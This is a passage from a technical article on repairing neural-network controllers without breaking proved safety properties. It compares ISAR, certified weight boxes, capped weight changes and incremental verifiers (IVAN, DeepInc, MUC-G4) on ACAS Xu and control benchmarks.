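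5. Move every region that no longer has a failing sample into the protected group, and go on to the next failing region.
6. When no failing regions remain or progress stalls, run the verifier on all the regions again.

Accepting a worse score now and then is the idea behind simulated annealing. It lets the search leave a poor solution that no small step would improve, and the chance of accepting a worse score is meant to shrink as the search goes on. (The formula in the paper has the sign reversed and would accept every worse score, which is probably a misprint.)

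The logarithm in the score acts as a barrier because it falls steeply as a margin approaches zero. Suppose a change raises the failing samples' average margin by 0.3. If it also lowers a protected margin from 2.0 to 1.8, the logarithm falls by only 0.11 and the score still rises. If it instead lowers a protected margin from 0.2 to 0.1, the logarithm falls by 0.69 and the score drops.

### What ISAR kept and what it lost

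Lu and colleagues tested ISAR on the underwater vehicle and on mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car must climb out of a valley within 110 seconds. They did not test an aircraft network. For comparison, they ran the same annealing without protection.

| Number of regions | Proved | Undecided | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, before repair | 141 | 963 | 896 |
| Underwater vehicle, ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 |
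| Underwater vehicle, no protection | 132 | 1,702 | 166 |
| Mountain car, before repair | 366 | 11 | 523 |
| Mountain car, ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 |
| Mountain car, no protection | 485 | 52 | 363 |

ISAR repaired 730 of the 896 failing regions (81.4%) for the underwater vehicle and 123 of 523 (23.5%) for mountain car. Every region with a proof before the repair still had one afterwards. Annealing without protection lost the proofs of 9 regions for the underwater vehicle and 29 for mountain car. A third method, which followed the gradient of the score, found no acceptable change.

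A region counts as repaired if none of its 100 samples fails, which bounds its failure rate at about 3% with 95% confidence. For the underwater vehicle, the number of proved regions rose by only 32, so ISAR produced a proof for at most 32 of the 730 repaired regions. For mountain car, the number rose by 103, so most of the 123 repairs ended in a proof.

The totals also show that some regions that lost their proofs began to fail on mountain car, but none did for the underwater vehicle. There, unprotected annealing repaired 730 regions and left 166 failing, which is the number expected if no new regions had failed. The 9 regions that lost their proofs therefore still had no failing samples. On mountain car it repaired 189 regions, which should have left 334 failing, but 363 failed. The extra 29 had shown no failures before, and only 11 regions were undecided at the start, so at least 18 of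 the 29 had started with a proof.

ISAR itself seems to have done some damage on mountain car. After 123 repairs, 400 regions should still have been failing, but the table lists 410. No proved region lost its proof, so the extra ten must have come from the 11 undecided regions. ISAR does not protect undecided regions, and a developer who reads only that it broke no verified region would miss this damage.

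The two tasks probably differed in success because their controllers failed by different amounts. In the underwater vehicle's failing regions, the worst run typically missed the limit by about a quarter of a metre. The car's worst runs typically ended 0.37 units short of the goal, on a track where even a perfect run passes it by only 0.15. Protection also reduced the number of regions repaired on mountain car, where unprotected annealing repaired 66 more, but not on the underwater vehicle.

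*Repairing Neural Network-based Control Policies with Safety Preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, reports the same two repair rates. It compares ISAR with more methods, including reinforcement learning, supervised repair and a shield that corrects the controller's actions while it runs. ISAR's repaired controllers had higher margins than those produced by the other methods.

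Using ISAR on ACAS Xu would be much harder. The two controllers have about 1,200 and 340 weights and biases, while a single ACAS Xu network has 13,305, and a random change to that many numbers is less likely to help. Each trial would also have to simulate every protected encounter, and encounters last a minute or more. The score might not guide the search well either, because an ACAS Xu network chooses among only five advisories, and a small weight change often leaves all its choices the same. The aircraft then fly exactly as before, and the margin does not change.

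### A certified range for each weight

ISAR has to run the verifier after the repair because its safeguard only checks samples. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, prove safety before the change. They look for a region around the current weights in which every network meets the specification. Any later update that stays inside the region is then safe, whatever data or training method produced it.

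In the method's main version, the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. If an update moves a weight outside its limits, the method sets it to the nearest limit. This step, called projection, needs no verifier.

The small network from earlier shows how it works. Its output is B − A, where A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, wx − 1), and the current value of w is 1. The property is that the output is at most −0.7 for every x from 0.75 to 0.9. Suppose only w may change, and u is its upper limit. Over this range of x:

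- A is at least 0.75.
- The sum in B is at most 0.9u − 1.
- If that sum is positive, the output is therefore at most 0.9u − 1.75.

This bound meets the requirement if u is at most 1.05 / 0.9, or about 1.167. Lowering w can only switch B off, so w needs no lower limit. If an update sets w to 1.1, projection leaves it unchanged. If an update sets w to 2, projection lowers it to about 1.167. Either way, the property holds without a new check.

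Projection also reduces an update that would reach 1.3, although the property would have held there, because the true limit is 4/3. The certified limit is lower because the calculation combines the smallest A, at x = 0.75, with the largest B, at x = 0.9, and no single input produces both. Splitting the range of x in half and bounding each half separately raises the certified limit to 1.25 but takes more computation.

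If several weights may change, a wider safe range for one can mean a narrower safe range for another. Let v, whose current value is 1, be the weight on x in unit A. If w may rise to 1.167, v cannot go below 1. If w may rise only to 1.1, unit B stays off throughout the range, and v can go down to 0.933.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a large box by widening its limits in small steps, with a penalty that grows when the bound on the worst network breaks the specification. They found that the largest box is not the most useful, because late in the search the box grows mostly along weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that matter for the next task stay nearly fixed. They therefore save several boxes during the search, certify each, and choose among them when an update arrives. To keep several specifications true, an update has to stay inside a certified box for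 each.

The experiments covered image recognition, hate-speech detection and the classification of reviews in several languages. Each specification set a minimum average accuracy on an earlier task, not a rule for every input in a region. On a sequence of five digit-recognition tasks, the method was competitive with methods that try to prevent forgetting but give no guarantee. In the two harder versions of the test, accuracy fell for all methods as tasks were added.

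An average over all possible inputs has to be estimated from examples, so this guarantee is statistical. With N examples and an accepted error probability of β, the estimated accuracy must exceed the required one by:

*√(ln(1/β) / 2N)*

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is 1.2 percentage points. An ACAS Xu property would not need it, because the bound could cover the property's whole input region, as in the example with x. But the calculation would then have to allow for ranges of inputs and weights at once, so the bounds would be looser.

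Loose bounds are already the method's main weakness. They widen from layer to layer, and a range on an early weight passes through every later layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may end up with almost no room to change. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers, so a box for its properties might leave room mainly in the last few. That could still be enough for some repairs, since Sotoudeh and Thakur fixed their ten slices of N(2,9) by changing only the output layer.

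A developer could certify a box in which N(2,9) satisfies properties 1, 3 and 4, and then retrain inside it to fix property 8. Only property 8 would need a new proof. However, the box might contain no network that satisfies property 8. Because the box underestimates the safe region, failing to find such a network would not show that the properties conflict.

Advance guarantees also appeal to regulators. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance that permits planned updates to a model if the developer can show in advance that they are safe. How to certify neural networks for aircraft is not yet settled, so it is unclear how much of an old approval a changed network could keep.

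### Small changes without a certificate

A simpler restriction is to cap each weight's change at a fixed percentage and hope that the other properties still hold. After finding that random changes of up to 5% altered no verdict, Yang, Chi and colleagues added this cap to ART and used the capped version to repair property 2 in five networks.

| Largest change per weight | Property 2 repaired | Property 1 holds | Properties 3 and 4 hold | Local robustness properties that hold |
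|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 70% |
| 3% | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 70–80% |
| 5% | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 70–80% |
| No cap (ordinary ART) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 60–70% |

Some of the missing cases are timeouts rather than violations. Even so, the cap prevented repairs and did not protect property 1 better than ordinary ART did. Its only visible benefit was that slightly more of the ten local robustness properties held. A percentage cap applies the same percentage to every weight, whereas a certified box can be narrow for the weights that matter to a property and wide for the rest.

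### Reusing the old proof's cases

If the developer changes the weights freely, a verifier has to prove the properties again, but it can start from the old proof. Most exact verifiers compute a quick bound on the output and, if the bound is too loose, split the problem into cases and bound each one. The old proof is a tree of these cases, and a slightly changed network will often need much the same tree.

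When w is 1.2 in the small network, bounding A and B separately gives an output of at most 0.08 − 0.75 = −0.67, which is not enough to prove the property. Splitting on whether unit B is active proves it. If B is inactive, the output is −x, which is at most −0.75. If B is active, the output is 0.2x − 1, which is at most −0.82. The proof took three bounds, one for the whole problem and one for each case.

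If w changes to 1.3, a verifier that has saved the split can check the two cases directly. The inactive case is unchanged, and the active one gives 0.3x − 1, which is at most −0.73, so two bounds are enough. If w is 1.4 instead, the active case can reach −0.64, and the verifier finds a real counterexample.

Reusing the cases is safe however much the weights have changed. For any weights, unit B is either active or inactive, so the cases together cover every input. A poor choice of cases can only make the proof take longer.

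*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that uses this idea. Starting from the final cases avoids computing at most about half of the bounds, since a tree with k final cases has 2k − 1 nodes. IVAN therefore also removes any split that improved the bound only slightly in the worse of its two cases, and keeps the later splits from only one side. It also considers new splits in a different order, starting with those that worked well in the old proof.

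In the worked example, a proof from scratch needs nine bounds. Starting from the old proof's final cases reduces this to five, and dropping one weak split at the top reduces it to three. On a real digit-recognition network, the largest gain came from shrinking a tree from 345 nodes to 28, which cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

The speed-ups depend on the kind of change. A value below 1 in the table means that IVAN was slower than starting again.

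| Change to the weights | ACAS Xu networks | Five image networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 bits | 9.5 | 1.9 to 4.4 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 3.1 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Random change, 2% | not tested | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Random change, 5% | not tested | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| Random change, 10% | not tested | 0.6 to 1.05 |

On the ACAS Xu networks, IVAN split the input ranges rather than the unit states, which works well with only five inputs. Its geometric mean speed-up on these networks was 3.8. After random changes of 10% to the weights, IVAN slowed verification on four of the five image networks because the old tree no longer suited the new weights and produced unhelpful splits. It also slowed verification slightly on easy problems, where keeping track of the tree took longer than the proof.

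For a change to the output layer alone, Ugare and colleagues prove how large the change can be before the old tree may stop working. Let m be the smallest margin by which any case in the old proof met the requirement, and let h be an upper bound on the length of the vector that the last hidden layer passes on. For a requirement that compares two scores, the old tree is certain to work if:

*√(sum of squared weight changes) ≤ m / (√2 × h)*

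A change in the output weights can move the difference between two scores by at most √2 × h times the size of the change. In an invented example with a margin of 3 and a length h of 20, the limit on the size of the change is 0.106. Spread evenly over the 250 output weights of an ACAS Xu network, that allows a change of only about 0.007 per weight. The tree may remain valid after much larger changes, but the verifier has to check that it does.

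### Reusing contradictions and counterexamples

DeepInc, the solver by Yang and colleagues, reuses more detailed information. It extends Marabou, the successor to the 2017 solver Reluplex. Marabou closes a case when it finds a linear equation that cannot be true within the known limits on its variables. Suppose a counterexample needs an output y of at least 0.3, and the equation is y = 0.4a + 0.6b. If a is at most 0.5 and b is zero, y can reach only 0.2, so the case contains no counterexample. If the weight of 0.4 changes to 0.42, y can reach only 0.21 and the same argument still works.

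For each closed case, DeepInc recomputes the limits with the new weights and looks for the contradiction again. It restarts the full search only where this fails. If the old network had a counterexample, DeepInc first searches the case that contained it, then the cases that the old search never reached, and finally those it had closed.

In tests on five ACAS Xu networks with weight changes of up to 5%, DeepInc was faster than Marabou on 81% of the problems and took half as long in total. Between 86% and 89% of the closed cases could be closed again without a new search, a share that hardly depended on the size of the change. Both solvers reached the 20,000-second time limit on one problem.

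DeepInc was about 42 times as fast as Marabou where the property still failed, but only about 1.6 times as fast where it still held. The gain was larger for failures because the new counterexample was usually in the same case as the old one. When it wasn't, DeepInc could be slower than starting again. Running the old counterexample through the new network takes a fraction of a millisecond and would probably have settled many of these failures, so the larger gain is less useful than it looks. Yang and colleagues did not compare DeepInc with this test.

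### Proofs for networks with missing units

IVAN and DeepInc both require the new network to have the same units as the old one, so they do not apply directly when pruning removes units. MUC-G4, by Li and Li, handles both rounding and the removal of units. It relies on minimal unsat cores, the smallest sets of assumptions that rule out a counterexample.

Suppose the old search closed a case because assuming that three units were inactive led to a contradiction. MUC-G4 leaves out one assumption at a time and checks whether the contradiction remains. In Li and Li's example, a single assumption is enough. A shorter core, meaning a smaller set of assumptions that still produces the contradiction, excludes more cases. Among all possible patterns of 300 units, a core of three assumptions excludes one in eight, and a core of one excludes half.

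MUC-G4 first checks which of the old cores still produce a contradiction in the compressed network, then adds those to the new search as combinations to avoid. The search can split the remaining cases in whatever order suits the new network, whereas IVAN starts from a tree based on the old network.

Li and Li report a significant speed-up over traditional methods, but they used a solver they built themselves. Their tests are therefore better evidence that most old cores remain valid after rounding than that MUC-G4 would beat a leading verifier.

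### Whether full rechecking is affordable

A developer can usually recheck the ten properties just by running the verifier again. The verification competition's benchmark has 186 ACAS Xu problems, each with a limit of 116 seconds, so running them one after another takes less than six hours. If only N(2,9) has changed, its five problems take less than ten minutes.

Actual times can be much shorter. In tests by Ugare and colleagues after 16-bit rounding, the ordinary verifier took 305 seconds in total for all the problems that required more than a few splits, while IVAN took 32 seconds. Saving four and a half minutes hardly matters for a network that changes once a year.

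The choice of verifier matters more than the reuse of old proofs. On the one problem where both Marabou and DeepInc timed out, each ran for nearly as long as the whole competition set would take if every problem reached its time limit. If a verifier times out on a property after the network is changed, that property is unproven for the new network, even if it was proved for the old one.

Faster rechecking is useful when a developer must verify many versions of a network. Counterexample-guided repair runs the verifier in every round, and verification took up nearly all the repair time in Dong and colleagues' tests. Successive versions often differ only slightly, and IVAN and DeepInc work best on small changes. Yang and colleagues already use DeepInc during repair to decide when their capped repair can stop.

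Comparing a network with its lookup table is a larger task. Each ACAS Xu network has about 7 million boxes to check, and even at a hundredth of a second per box this would take 19 hours. Reusing old proofs would probably not help much, because IVAN gains nothing on easy problems, and most of these boxes are small and need few splits.

Closed-loop proofs can take even more computing time. In the first study by Lu and colleagues, whose controllers are far smaller than an ACAS Xu network, verifying one region took an average of 233 seconds for the underwater vehicle and 1,960 seconds for mountain car. That comes to about 130 processor-hours for the vehicle's 2,000 regions and 490 for mountain car's 900. ISAR needs a full verification run both before and after the repair.

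For HorizontalCAS, finding the possible advisories in every cell took Julian and Kochenderfer 227 processor-hours for 40 networks. If one network changes, only that network has to be analyzed again, which would take about six processor-hours if the work is evenly spread. If no cell allows an advisory that it did not allow before, the closed-loop proof still holds without a new search, because the old search already followed every advisory that the changed network can give. Otherwise, the search has to run again from the states that the new advisories affect.

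Rechecking can detect a broken property but cannot restore it. If repairing property 2 breaks property 3, the developer has to return to the old weights, or repair the network again with both properties as requirements and then recheck everything.
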